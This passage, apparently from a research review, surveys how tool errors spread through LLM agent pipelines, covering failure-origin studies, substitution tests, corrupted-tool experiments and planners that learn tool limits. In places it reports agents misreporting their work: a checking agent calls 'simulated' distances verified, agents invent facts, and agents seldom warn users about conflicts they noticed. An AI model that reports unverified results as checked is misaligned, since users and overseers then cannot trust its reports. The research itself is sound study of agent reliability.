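The failures did about the same harm at both points. But they were explicit errors that didn't change anything in the household or use up any of the agent's remaining actions. They also didn't waste any work or give later steps a wrong value to reuse. The experiment isolates the effect of having failures in the agent's history, and their position seems to matter little for that effect, at least in the first half of a run.

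The same paper shows that comparing natural runs can exaggerate the harm done by failed actions. Runs without any failed action succeeded 40.1% of the time, while those in which failures took up at least 40% of the text succeeded 6.7% of the time. Inserting failures on purpose lowered the success rate by at most 8.8 percentage points. Hard tasks probably account for much of the gap between the two groups of natural runs.

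*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tests silent errors by altering the agent's first tool call after the agent has written it. The test software replaces one important argument with a wrong but valid value, such as Manchester for London or a date 180 days off, so the agent receives a normal-looking answer to the wrong question. The main experiment always makes the swap in the first call, so its results can't show whether a later swap would do less harm.

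None of these experiments isolates the effect of a silent tool error's position in a task. An experiment could do this by changing a number by the same proportion at, say, the second, fifth or ninth call of the same task. The tools at those points would have to be similar, because early calls tend to fetch information and late ones tend to act on it. Some runs with a late error should also get extra steps afterwards, to show how much of any difference is due to the time left for repair.

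### Where 95 failed runs went wrong

Without such experiments, the main evidence on early errors comes from records of failures. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents divide up a task. Nearly all the runs came from Who&When, a public collection in which the agents had to answer research questions. Anthropic's AI model Claude read each run in full and filled in a form with 38 fields. These included the origin of the failure, defined as the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final result, and the symptom, defined as the step at which the system gave its failing output as final or the run ended.

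In the Who&When runs, the median origin was 0.18 of the way through the run, and the median gap between origin and symptom was 0.67 of the run's length. In 72% of all the failed runs (68 runs), the record contained evidence against the error before the failure. No agent acted on that evidence in 88% of the 68 runs. In 41 the agents never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. In one of those 19, a checking agent remarked that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

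So the typical failure began early, had a long time to spread, and was in principle avoidable. Wang and colleagues cite a larger study of 1,794 coding-agent runs in which the first error also usually came early and its symptoms much later. But several features of the 95 runs make the figures look more dramatic than they are.

Many of the runs were short. About two thirds of those from Who&When had a median length of nine steps, and 0.18 falls on the second step of a nine-step run. The long gap also follows partly from the definitions, because the symptom usually comes at or near the end of a run, however early the fault starts.

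Recording the earliest fault also makes the origin appear earlier, but this can't fully explain the result. Claude found a second, independent fault in 34 of the 95 runs. If faults were spread evenly over a run and about a third of runs had two, the median position of the first would be about 0.41, well after 0.18.

A more serious problem is that few of the faults began in tools. Claude attributed 40 to wrong decisions, 25 to facts or results that an agent had made up, ten to an agent misreading or dropping something it had received, and only eight to a tool interface or an external system. The study therefore mostly covers mistakes by planners and other agents. An inaccurate tool might produce a different pattern, although a false belief can spread in the same way whatever its source. Misread information may travel further, since the median distance to the symptom was 8.5 steps for misread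 or dropped observations and 5 for invented facts. With only ten runs in the first group, that difference could be chance.

Nobody has checked Claude's forms against human ones, but the Who&When collection includes human judgments of the decisive mistake in each run. The origin Claude identified was within one step of that mistake in 59% of cases. When the two were further apart, Claude usually chose the earlier step, often because a plan already contained the false assumption that a later step acted on. In 16 of the 29 annotated runs of one system, Magentic-One, the final answer came from the surrounding software after a content filter had stopped the agent in charge. It is doubtful that the early fault caused the failure in those runs.

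Above all, the sample leaves out every run in which the agents recovered, so it can't show how dangerous early errors are. Suppose 60 of 100 failures began with an early error. The systems may have made 60 early errors, all of them fatal, or made 600 and repaired 540. Both cases produce the same 60 failures, so distinguishing them requires data on successful runs. For the same reason, the sample must also understate how often agents use contrary evidence.

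When agents in the failed runs did respond to a problem, they typically made a new plan that changed the next action but kept the false belief behind the problem, so it came back in another form. Claude judged that returning the agent to its state just before the problem began would have been enough in 35 of the runs. In 56, the agent would have repeated the fault because it was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping.

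### When a multi-step agent loses to a form

Another approach is to compare a multi-step agent with a system that has fewer steps where it could go wrong. Narasimhan (2026) did this in *Less Is More* for static analysis, the examination of program code without running it. The 20 tasks were questions such as how a user's input reaches a database call, and they could be answered using an analysis program called Joern. In one design, the language model wrote a query in Joern's own language. In another, it filled in a structured form, which ordinary code turned into a query. In the third, it worked as an agent with five tools and up to ten steps. Each model attempted every task three times.

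| Design | Qwen 2.5 72B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes the query | 43.3% | 31.7% | 30.0% |
| Model fills in a form | 58.3% | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Agent with tools | 25.0% | 15.0% | 15.0% |

The agent came last with every model and never solved a task that the form could not. With the largest model, it got 38.1% of the simplest questions right but only 16.7% of those that combine several kinds of analysis, roughly as expected if errors built up over the steps. In one common failure, the agent chose a tool that returned a large and only partly relevant set of results, then reasoned wrongly from it, which also looks like harm from a poor early result.

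Narasimhan warns that the experiment did not isolate compounding. The agent took 4.8 steps on average. Narasimhan calculates that 90% reliability per step would give about 59% success, which is close to the form's score and far above the agent's 25%. Compounding alone would explain the agent's score only if each step were right about 75% of the time, and nobody measured the per-step rate.

Other causes contributed. In 8 of 60 runs, the agent reached the step limit without an answer. Sometimes it had the correct result but garbled it in its final reply, which is a late error. When Narasimhan gave credit for partly matching answers, the score rose to 35%. The form also had an advantage because Narasimhan wrote its code to cover every task in the test. The models date from 2024, so the agent's score is a poor guide to how current models would perform. Still, the result shows that a design with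 fewer decisions can be much more accurate when the range of questions is known in advance.

### Why a more accurate early tool may not help

Improving the first tool sometimes makes the system worse, even though poor early results do so much damage.

Suppose the text reader drops decimal points, so that €1,740.00 becomes 174000. A developer noticed this and made the next step divide by 100. The two errors cancel, and the supplier receives the correct amount, $1,914.00. Then a new version of the text reader gets the decimal point right, but the next step still divides by 100, so the supplier receives $19.14. Every payment is now wrong, even though the text reader would do better on any test of it alone.

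Researchers knew of such effects before language-model agents existed. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) examined a three-step system for captioning photographs. A detector listed words for the picture's contents, a language model turned the words into 500 possible captions without access to the picture, and a ranking model chose the best. For one photograph of a teddy bear with glasses, the detector wrongly listed a computer, and the system wrote "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer." When people corrected the word list, the new caption described a person wearing glasses and holding a teddy bear, although the photograph showed no person. The language model had apparently assigned too low a probability to a bear with glasses.

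Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021), in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, trace the problem to the lack of a specification, an exact statement of what counts as correct output. They contrast the captioning system with tax software, where each part has a definite right answer and correcting one part should at most expose mistakes in the others. A learned model has no such specification and can come to rely on the usual mistakes in its input. Hand-written rules can do so too if nobody writes down what they expect, as the decimal point example shows.

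But the teddy bear was an exception. Nushi and colleagues had people correct the output of each part for 1,000 images and then judge the final captions.

| Corrected part | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector, both | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Ranking model | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

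Correcting the detector helped a good deal on average. Only the corrections to activities, such as "holding" or "sitting", didn't help on their own, because the language model often couldn't make a sensible sentence from them. The largest gain came from improving the last part, the ranking model, which surprised the system's designers. A better ranking model can make up for an earlier error as long as at least one good caption is still on the list.

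Developers can often fix a mismatch by adjusting or retraining the later parts. Wu and colleagues asked whether an improvement can still do harm after that, and called such a case a self-defeating improvement. Let v be an early model, w a later one that uses its output, and ℓ the error of each on its own test. Developers replace v with v′ and retrain w to get w′. The improvement is self-defeating if

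ℓ(v′) ≤ ℓ(v), but ℓ(w′) > ℓ(w)

Improving an early model can harm a later one if the improved model discards information the later one needs. For example, a model trained to tell cats from dogs may improve by treating all dogs alike, which leaves less information for a later model that has to recognise breeds.

Wu and colleagues found a realistic case in self-driving car software. One model estimated distances from a pair of camera images, and others used its estimates to find cars and pedestrians. A new version of the distance model reduced the average error from 1.28 to 1.21, but one car detector's score fell from 39.91 to 38.75, even after retraining. The new version was more accurate within 20 metres but less accurate beyond that, where most of the cars were.

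One of the two pedestrian detectors lost more, falling from 34.42 to 27.64, even though the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres. The cause was the detector's training, which included distant pedestrians whose shapes had become noisier. When the researchers trained it on nearby pedestrians alone, the new distance model raised its score from 30.53 to 34.20. An improvement that seems to fail may therefore need a change in the later tool before it helps. Some researchers go further and train tools to work together.

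Comparable tests on language-model agents are hard to find, even from 2025 and 2026. A general-purpose planner may be less prone to the problem because it hasn't adapted to one particular tool. But developers write instructions and small fixes to work around their tools' faults, and those can backfire just as the division by 100 did.

The closest recent evidence is about where extra information helps most. Yu and colleagues gave their agents passages from a search, either at the start of the workflow or at one agent chosen using their model of error propagation. Adding passages at the start helped, but adding them at the chosen agent was more accurate with all three language models and used less text.

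### The substitution test

The corrections by Nushi and colleagues are an example of a substitution test, which measures how much one tool's errors lower a pipeline's success rate. The tester replaces the tool's output with the true answer, reruns all the later steps and compares the success rates. For the invoice agent, people would type in the correct totals, and the agent would continue from there.

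By the product rule, perfect totals should raise the agent's success rate from 86.4% to 96.0%. If the rate rises above 96.0%, the text reader's output must have been harming later steps in ways that its own score doesn't capture. If it rises less, either other tools fail on the same invoices or a later step was already making up for the text reader's mistakes.

An agent's planner may choose different calls once it has the true value, and its choices can also vary by chance from run to run, so the tester needs many runs of each version. Getting the true answers can also be expensive. Nushi and colleagues spent 1,850 dollars correcting all three parts and judging the results, and almost half of that went to language-model corrections.

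The test shows the gain from a perfect tool, and the gain from a better but still imperfect one may be much smaller. In the self-driving software, true distances would have raised the car detector's score from 39.91 to 68.06. That result would give a developer good reason to improve the distance model, but the actual improvement lowered the score. Substituting partly corrected output, a variation Nushi and colleagues suggest, would give a more realistic forecast.

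Yu and colleagues ran a related repair test on agents. They disabled the roles of certain agents, which brought accuracy down to about 17%, and then restored one agent's original instructions. When their model chose which agent to restore, accuracy rose to 31%, close to the intact system's 32%. Accuracy recovered less when they chose the agent whose output had changed most. An agent's output can change a lot just because its input was bad, so the most visible damage may appear several steps after its source.

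A robot pipeline illustrates what remains unknown without a substitution test. *Creative Robot Tool Use by Counterfactual Reasoning* (Akbulut, Satheesh and colleagues, 2026) describes software that helps robots find substitutes for a missing tool, such as a walking cane in place of a hockey stick to pull an object closer. The software suggests which features of the known tool might matter, divides a 3D model of the tool into parts, alters the parts one at a time, and tests the altered versions in a simulation. It then looks for real objects with the features that mattered.

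The program that divides the model into parts succeeded only about 66% of the time. The researchers still judged it good enough, since the whole system identified suitable tools in 90% of cases for pulling, 66.7% for reaching a high shelf and 40% for scooping sweets. They also reported that the first step missed about 4% of the relevant features and that the software couldn't carry out about 14% of the proposed alterations. Multiplying the three success rates (0.96 × 0.86 × 0.66) gives about 54%, which matches none of the whole system's results.

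The product rule doesn't really apply here, because the figures measure different things. The first two concern single features, and the software divides up the known tool once, before any search for substitutes. People could also step in, as when the software failed to separate the blade of a downloaded hockey stick from its shaft and the researchers fixed this by painting the blade a different colour.

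Akbulut and colleagues made one substitution, giving the system full 3D models of the candidate objects and testing those directly in the simulation. Success rose from 90% to 100% for pulling, from 40% to 50% for scooping and from 66.7% to 100% for reaching. But this bypassed several steps at once, so it doesn't show how much the faulty divisions lowered success. To measure that, someone would have to divide the known tools into parts by hand and leave the rest of the system unchanged.

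## Do agents notice when a tool gives a wrong result?

A wrong tool result does harm only if the planner uses it. If the invoice agent caught and corrected half of its text reader's mistakes, the reader's 90% step reliability would in effect become 95%. Researchers measure how often agents catch errors by deliberately corrupting tool results and observing what the agents do next. Agents accept many of the errors, including some that contradict information they already have.

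### A broken calculator

*Tools Fail* (Sun et al., 2024) used a broken calculator to demonstrate the problem. Five language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, received 300 arithmetic problems such as 9 × (20 + 7), each with a calculator's answer that had a changed digit, missing or extra digits, or the wrong sign. Accuracy fell up to 47% below the models' best without a calculator. The models tended to copy the wrong answer and make up a justification for it.

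A one-line warning that the tool could be wrong helped the weaker models a lot. When the models reasoned step by step, the warning raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81%, but GPT-4's only from 86% to 89%.

In a second test, the models only had to accept or reject an answer. GPT-4 made the right choice in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the prompt, and the larger models could often reject a wrong answer to a problem they couldn't solve themselves. The number of changed characters affected detection more than the size of the numerical error did. The invoice agent's €1,140.00 differs from the true €1,740.00 in a single character, so it is among the harder errors to catch.

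### Fourteen models and three tools

Newer models still have the problem. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 of them as agents that wrote their own tool calls. For web search, they used 418 factual questions and had a language model rewrite the search results to support a plausible wrong answer, such as that Olaf Scholz is still Germany's chancellor. The second tool was a sub-agent, another language model that summarises documents on request, and they replaced one main claim in each summary with a false one.

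The third tool was a code executor, which runs programs the agent writes. The agents used it for 300 arithmetic problems with one operation each, and the researchers changed every number o in its output to

o′ = ± o × r or o′ = ± o ÷ r, where r = 1 + p/100

with p between 1 and 100. The size of the result was therefore off by at most a factor of two, and its sign was wrong half the time.

The adoption rate is the share of runs in which the agent's final answer contains the planted error, counting only runs in which a tool returned that error. A high rate isn't necessarily a fault, since an agent may call a tool because it doesn't know the answer. The override rate is the adoption rate on items that the model gets right without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

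| Average of 14 models | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without the tool | 54.7% | 28.8% | 85.3% |
| Adoption rate | 68.0% | 40.1% | 35.5% |
| Override rate | 56.4% | 26.8% | 33.5% |

Adoption rates varied widely by model and by tool, which the averages don't show. Gemini 3.7 Flash adopted 41.1% of the search errors, while GPT-5.4 nano adopted 83.4%. Muse Glimmer 30B adopted only 4.9% of the code executor's errors but 67.7% of those from search. None of the 14 models resisted errors from all three tools.

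The code executor's average probably understates how often agents adopt realistic errors. Agents adopted 56.3% of wrong numbers that had the correct sign but 14.7% of those with the wrong sign, and few real faults flip a sign. The rate also varied by operation, from 13.0% for addition to 57.1% for logarithms, presumably because a model can check an addition without help.

Agents sometimes accepted even absurd results. When the search results gave an unrelated answer, such as "11" for the chancellor's name, agents adopted it in 12.6% of runs. They adopted invented answers, such as the name "Teslan Fengrave", in 36.9% of runs.

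Yang and colleagues also tested four stronger models on 90 of the search questions. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 had adoption rates of 49% to 59% and override rates of 33% to 40%. They appear to do better than the other 14, but the override rates are based on few questions, and the 95% interval for Sonnet 5's override rate runs from 14% to 55%. None of the four is its maker's strongest model today.

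Agents are most vulnerable to a tool's errors when they have no other source. In another test, seven models answered multiple-choice questions about long documents that only the sub-agent could read, and they adopted the planted error in 94.7% of runs. The invoice agent is in much the same position if it relies on the text reader and never looks at the scan.

Errors from two tools compounded roughly as the product rule predicts. In 54 tasks, six models had to look up a literary fact, find the matching number in a table and use it in a calculation. With correct results, they solved 98.4% of the tasks using search and the code executor, and 98.8% using the sub-agent and the code executor. When both tools returned errors, accuracy fell to 19.8% and 26.2%. To succeed, an agent now had to resist both errors. In the search version, agents adopted 62.6% of the wrong facts and 52.7% of the wrong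 calculations, and

(1 − 0.626) × (1 − 0.527) = 0.177

which is close to the observed 19.8%. The same calculation for the sub-agent version gives 22.9%. Some runs never received both errors, which may explain why actual accuracy was slightly higher in both versions.

### Doubts that don't change the answer

An agent can question a result and still adopt it. Yang and colleagues examined the reasoning traces, the text that some models write before they answer, from runs whose final answer contained the planted error. In such runs with the code executor, two Qwen models mentioned some conflict 88% and 96% of the time, and stated the correct value 73% and 64% of the time. Across search and code, only 4.2% of the final answers containing a planted error included a warning to the user.

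One likely reason agents miss wrong results is that they check a tool by calling it again. Nearly every model made more calls when the code executor's results were wrong. But the executor multiplied all results for a given problem by the same factor, so running the program again gave the same wrong result.

Siding with the tool is also often the better bet. Suppose a tool is right with probability t and the model's own answer is right with probability a, independently. If exactly one of them is right, the odds that it is the tool are

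t(1 − a) : (1 − t)a

and they favour the tool whenever t > a. The models solved 85.3% of the arithmetic problems unaided, and a normal code executor is right far more often than that. A model that can't settle a conflict therefore has good reason to go with the executor, unless something about the result gives the error away.

Even so, the models could have caught more of the errors. Six models adopted 40.2% of the wrong numbers when these came from the code executor, but 1.8% when the prompt presented the same numbers as information from the user. The models evidently could do the calculation themselves, since they had no tool in the user version.

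Search gives an agent fewer grounds for doubt than running code does. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), a paper on how sure agents are of their answers, notes that faulty code often causes an error message, whereas a web search typically returns something whether or not it is relevant or accurate. Agents then treat having searched as evidence that their answer is right.

### How a tool can be worse than no tool

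An agent with a bad tool can do worse than one with no tool. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) ran the same agents with a tool that returned correct evidence, misleading evidence or no evidence, while keeping the prompt, available actions and step limit the same.

Without evidence, the agent answers from memory and is sometimes right. Misleading evidence pushes that answer aside and puts a wrong one in its place, or sends the agent on a fruitless search. Let C, N and W be the average scores with correct, no and wrong evidence. If the tool is right in a share t of runs and wrong in the rest, the average score is tC + (1 − t)W, and the tool is worth having only if

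t > (N − W) / (C − W)

The last column of the table shows this formula applied to the measured scores. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia pages, and the score measures word overlap between an answer and the correct one. The task in FEVER is to judge whether evidence supports a claim.

| Task and model | Correct evidence | No evidence | Wrong evidence | Tool must be right in |
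|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 | 44% of runs |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 | 79% of runs |
| FEVER, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 | 77% of runs |
| School maths with calculator, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 | 55% of runs |

GPT-4o has more built-in knowledge than Qwen2.5-7B, so a good search tool helps it less and a bad one hurts it more. The same tool can therefore improve a weak planner's results and worsen a strong one's.

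These figures are from runs in which the bad tool was wrong throughout. When only the first search was misleading, Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1 on HotpotQA, not far below its 44.8 with correct evidence. The wrong evidence in the table was also crude, since it came from unrelated passages. GPT-4o used nearly all of its eight steps looking for something better. But passages on the right topic that lacked the answer still lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score to 9.5, well below its score with no evidence.

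Rejecting bad evidence helps only if the agent has a good answer of its own. Zhang and colleagues added a filter that discarded a result when two versions of it disagreed. The filter blocked every corrupted result for Qwen2.5-7B but raised the model's score by at most 5.9 points. It lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B, which had scored only 2.9 without evidence, by up to 4.8 points.

### Noticing a fault in the middle of a task

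In longer tasks, an agent has to notice an error while keeping track of a plan. Kraishan tested this with 1,920 runs of six models on tasks such as booking travel and managing files. Agents noticed 58.8% of the silent errors, but they also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases where the call had worked, so a silent error made a report only 32 percentage points more likely.

Agents noticed the three kinds of loud error almost equally often, even though the errors called for different responses, so agents seem to react to the error message rather than to the content of a result. Zhu and colleagues found that recovery was 37.15% lower after silent failures than after explicit ones. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* by Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), 6% to 26% of runs with a tool fault ended in a confident wrong answer, and adding a monitor reduced that share.

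Evidence is mixed on whether reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they reply, handle tool errors better than ordinary models. Kraishan compared three reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often, changed their next action 10.4 points more often, and recovered about equally often. But Yang and colleagues found that reasoning made two Qwen models less likely to adopt search errors, with the rate falling from 75.7% to 57.7% in one and from 81.9% to 63.1% in the other.

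The two studies measured different things, which may explain the conflict. Kraishan counted a fault as noticed only if the agent's next message showed that it had noticed, but a reasoning model may deal with a doubt without mentioning it.

Kraishan also told two models to briefly check every result, but this changed nothing. The warning in the broken calculator test worked much better, perhaps because the models there had only one answer to judge and no plan to carry out.

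Making an agent reconsider its answer may work better than giving it an instruction. In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) corrupted one tool result in each of a set of maths problems. When their software returned the agent's first answer and asked it to reconsider, accuracy rose from 72.4% to 100% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 81.5% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 5. When checking was optional, accuracy stayed between 79% and 85%, because the agents often didn't check. However, the problems were easy enough to solve without a tool, and repeating the corrupted call gave the correct result.

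### Checks that return the same error

Checking a tool's result helps only if the check produces better evidence. *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) studied this with ToxicBench, a set of data-analysis tasks. For example, an agent has to find the store with the highest revenue, and the tool returns the right amount with the wrong store's name. The amount looks reasonable, so the agent can catch the mistake only by checking the original table. GPT-based agents succeeded on 92% to 99% of 118 tasks without such errors, and the errors lowered their success rates by 26 to 39 percentage points.

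With Claude Haiku 4.5, a second attempt from scratch raised success from 89% to 100%. When the second attempt instead received the first answer and was asked to verify it, success was only 90%, or 97% with a checklist added. The fault affected only the first suitable result, so any second attempt could find correct data, with or without an instruction to verify.

Tao and Yin then corrupted later results as well. In 101 of 1,572 runs, the agent made a fresh check and still gave the planted answer. In 78 of those, every relevant check had returned corrupted data too. Counting how often an agent checks its results can therefore give a false sense of safety.

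### Prompts, labels and training

Yang and colleagues tested three instructions on six models: to compare each result with what the agent already knew ("Compare"), to look for independent evidence if the two conflicted ("Verify"), and to report any conflict to the user ("Disclose"). The table shows accuracy when the tool was right and the adoption rate when it was wrong.

| Tool and measure | No instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
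|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, accuracy | 94.2% | 90.9% | 94.2% | 93.3% |
| Web search, adoption | 75.4% | 67.6% | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| Sub-agent, accuracy | 68.1% | 63.7% | 69.9% | 66.4% |
| Sub-agent, adoption | 39.0% | 29.3% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Code executor, accuracy | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Code executor, adoption | 40.2% | 31.2% | 30.4% | 38.6% |

"Verify" has the best balance, since it lowered adoption of errors from all three tools without making the agents less accurate when the tools were right. But the agents still adopted most of the search errors, and the effect varied by model. "Verify" cut GPT-5.4 nano's adoption of code errors from 60.4% to 31.3% but did not reduce its adoption of search errors.

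Reliability labels had a smaller effect. When each search result carried the label "low reliability" and the prompt told the agents to consider it, they adopted 70.3% of the errors, compared with 74.9% under "high reliability". Without that instruction, the labels made no clear difference.

Training helped little. The most consistent method, which trained models to prefer answers that did not adopt a planted error, lowered adoption in all three models, but by at most 4.7 points. Training on examples of successful runs made GPT-OSS-20B worse in both respects, even when the examples included runs in which a model had resisted errors. Most methods used only a few hundred examples, so larger experiments might do better.

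A simple classifier could use the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, to tell correct results from corrupted ones almost perfectly, even among results the model accepted. Yang and colleagues also tried shifting the activations in the direction associated with corrupted results. A small shift lowered Qwen3-30B's adoption rate from 58% to 45%. A larger one lowered it to 3%, but the model's accuracy with correct results fell from 100% to 10%.

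### The cost of doubt

That collapse illustrates the main objection to making agents more sceptical. Most tools are right most of the time, so an agent that doubts every result loses much of their benefit. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026), a benchmark of when agents rely on partners, describes the trade-off between accepting unreliable work, which can spread errors, and checking everything, which defeats the purpose of delegating it.

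Agents can also fail by doubting a tool that is right. *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (2026) describes a group of agents that used a tool to help divide shared resources. Some of them mistook the resources they could see for the whole supply and judged the tool's plan impossible. The group ended without a valid plan, although it had found one without the tool.

Planted errors may exaggerate the danger too, because researchers design many of them to be believable. *ToolGate* (2026) studied errors that tools made on their own, using agents that answer questions about images. In 309 cases where the tool was wrong and the agent had been right beforehand, the agent switched to a wrong answer 13.9% of the time. That rate is well below the override rates in the experiments with planted errors, but these agents could check the tool's output against the image. The figure is also rough,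 because a model judged which tool results were wrong, and two rounds of its labels disagreed in 35% of cases.

The studies measure the cost of doubt in different ways.

| Study | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Correct answers rejected, in a test with 300 correct and 300 wrong ones | Smaller models rejected many correct answers after a warning |
| Yang and colleagues | Accuracy when the tool is right | "Compare" cost 3.3 points in search, "verify" almost nothing |
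| Zhang and colleagues | Score with correct evidence minus score with none | Ignoring a good search tool would cost GPT-4o 13.1 points and Qwen2.5-7B 22.5 |
| Kraishan | Problems reported when the call had worked | 26.8% of cases |
| Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi | Correct results flagged as wrong | 1 in 31 for each model, with no loss of accuracy |
| Tao and Yin | Success with correct results, and time per run | A second attempt took the average run from 17 seconds to between 34 and 40 |

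Whether doubt pays depends on how often the tool is wrong. On the search questions that allow a direct comparison, "compare" prevented 5.3 adoptions for every 100 wrong results and cost 3.3 correct answers for every 100 right ones. Suppose every prevented adoption became a correct answer, which is generous. If search is wrong on a share u of questions, the instruction raises accuracy only if

5.3u > 3.3(1 − u)

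that is, if search is wrong more than 38% of the time. "Verify" prevented 4.0 adoptions per 100 wrong results at almost no cost in accuracy, so it would pay even with a fairly reliable tool, apart from the time spent on extra searches.

This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. For the invoice agent, a needless check delays a payment by a few seconds, while the misread digit left the supplier 660 dollars short, so many needless checks would be worth making to catch one such error. Checking only the faint scans would cause fewer delays, but the planner would need a record of where its text reader tends to fail.

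## Can a planner learn where each tool stops working?

A planner has learned a tool's limits if it can predict whether the tool will succeed on a new input and acts on that prediction, for example by choosing another tool, checking the result more carefully or skipping the step.

Suppose the invoice agent, whose text reader gets 98% of crisp scans right but only 58% of the one in five that are faint, could also call a slower reader that gets 85% of both kinds right. A planner that compares only the averages, 90% and 85%, would always call the first reader. A planner that sends faint scans to the slower one would get the total right in

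0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.954

of cases, which would raise the agent's end-to-end success from 86.4% to 91.6%.

The planner also has to recognise faint scans. If it misclassified one in ten scans of each kind, the readings would be right 93.8% of the time, and the agent would lose nearly a third of the gain. To make a useful prediction, the planner therefore needs to know how well each tool handles each kind of input and which kind it has been given.

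### Written notes on past results

*TOOLMEM* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave a planner written notes about its tools, which were six language models and six image generators. Each note describes something the tool is proficient at, good at, bad at or weak at. For example, a note might describe the image generator SDXL-Base as good at rendering short text. These notes are more specific than the "low reliability" labels that had little effect in the earlier search experiment.

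A language model writes the notes from a task, the tool's result and a rating of that result by a person or GPT-4. It retrieves the six most similar existing notes in each category, then adds, corrects, merges or deletes notes. For each new task, the planner receives the twelve most relevant notes from each category and predicts the rating, from 1 to 5, that the tool would get.

The notes came from about 200 tasks for each type of tool. They reduced the average error in predicted ratings by 14.8% for language models and 28.7% for image generators, compared with the same planner without notes. The table gives the figures for language models, including the correlation between predicted and actual ratings.

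| Tool | Error without notes | Error with notes | Correlation without notes | Correlation with notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | 1.77 | 1.08 | −0.01 | 0.41 |
| Gemma 2B | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Qwen 110B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

About nine tenths of the reduction in error comes from one tool, the tiny Qwen1.5 0.5B. A planner could achieve much of that just by learning that the tool is weak overall. The correlations are better evidence that the planner learned where each tool stops working, because knowing that a tool is weak overall doesn't help it tell the tool's better results from its worse ones. The correlations rose for five of the six tools, although even a correlation of 0.41 leaves most of the variation unexplained.

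Xiao and colleagues also tested whether the planner could predict which of two tools would do better on a task. With notes, it predicted the winner in 27% of text cases and 33% of image cases, compared with 6% and 9% without them. These figures can be below the 50% expected from a coin toss because a predicted tie counted as a miss. When the planner saw twelve similar past results instead of notes, it predicted the winner in 9% of text cases and 27% of image cases.

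A planner that has learned each tool's limits should find the exceptions, where the usually weaker tool does better. In the comparison of Qwen 110B with Qwen1.5 0.5B, the planner picked the right winner 62% of the time but never correctly predicted a win for the smaller model. It had apparently learned only that the larger model is usually better. The notes on image generators were more useful, and the planner's F1 score for exceptions rose from 0.09 to 0.32. This score runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed exceptions and false alarms.

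*Towards Robust Tool Use in Agents via Experience-Driven Adaptive Guidance* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method, ExpG, for ordinary software tools. A language model answers ten yes-or-no questions about each past call. They cover whether the agent chose the right tool at the right time and gave it correct input, and whether the tool then worked as expected. The answers can therefore show whether a failure came from the tool, the input or the plan. Another model summarises the answers as advice, which the planner receives the next time it uses the tool.

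Across three benchmarks, this advice raised the average success rate of Qwen3-8B from 74.4% to 81.8%. The much larger Qwen3-235B reached 78.5% without it. But the advice also covers things like how to fill in a call and which tool has to run first, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from knowing the tools' limits.

Notes can be only as accurate as the ratings they are based on. If the model that reviews past calls accepts an incorrect invoice total of €1,140.00 because it looks plausible, the notes will list that call as a success. Silent errors could therefore make a tool look more reliable than it is.

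### Training on judged outcomes

A planner can also learn by trying many tools on the same task and seeing which results score best. *From Plans to Pixels* (Sundara Rajan, Singh and Lee, 2026) applies this method to requests to change advertisements, such as adapting one for a rural audience. Two models share the planning. One lists sub-tasks, such as replacing the slogan, and the other chooses a tool for each and, where necessary, a region of the image. The tools include two editors that work on the whole image and one that changes only a selected region.

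For the training data, the researchers tried the permitted combinations of tool and region on each sub-task. They ran each combination twice, because these tools give varying results, and had GPT-5 rate every result from 0 to 5 on three criteria. The reward for a single result is

R = (IE × IP × VQ)^(1/3)

where IE measures how well the edit follows the instruction, IP how well it preserves everything else, and VQ the visual quality. With a geometric mean like this, one bad rating costs more than it would in an ordinary average. Ratings of 5, 5 and 1 give a reward of 2.9 rather than 3.7. The researchers averaged the rewards of the two results and trained the second model to choose the combinations that scored highest.

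Some sub-tasks were beyond every tool. If even the best combination scored below a set threshold, the researchers removed the sub-task and retrained the first model on the shortened plans, so that it would stop planning such edits. The model learns the limits of the tool set as a whole. The average best score per sub-task rose from 4.17 to 4.31, but removing the lowest scores from a list always raises its average, so the increase doesn't show that the finished images improved. Removing sub-tasks also means that users who wanted those edits won't get them.

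The training has a more serious gap, because it scores every edit as if the tool had made it on the original image. If x is the original, xₜ₋₁ the image after the earlier edits, and fₜ the tool used at step t, the approximation is

Rₜ(fₜ(xₜ₋₁)) ≈ Rₜ(fₜ(x))

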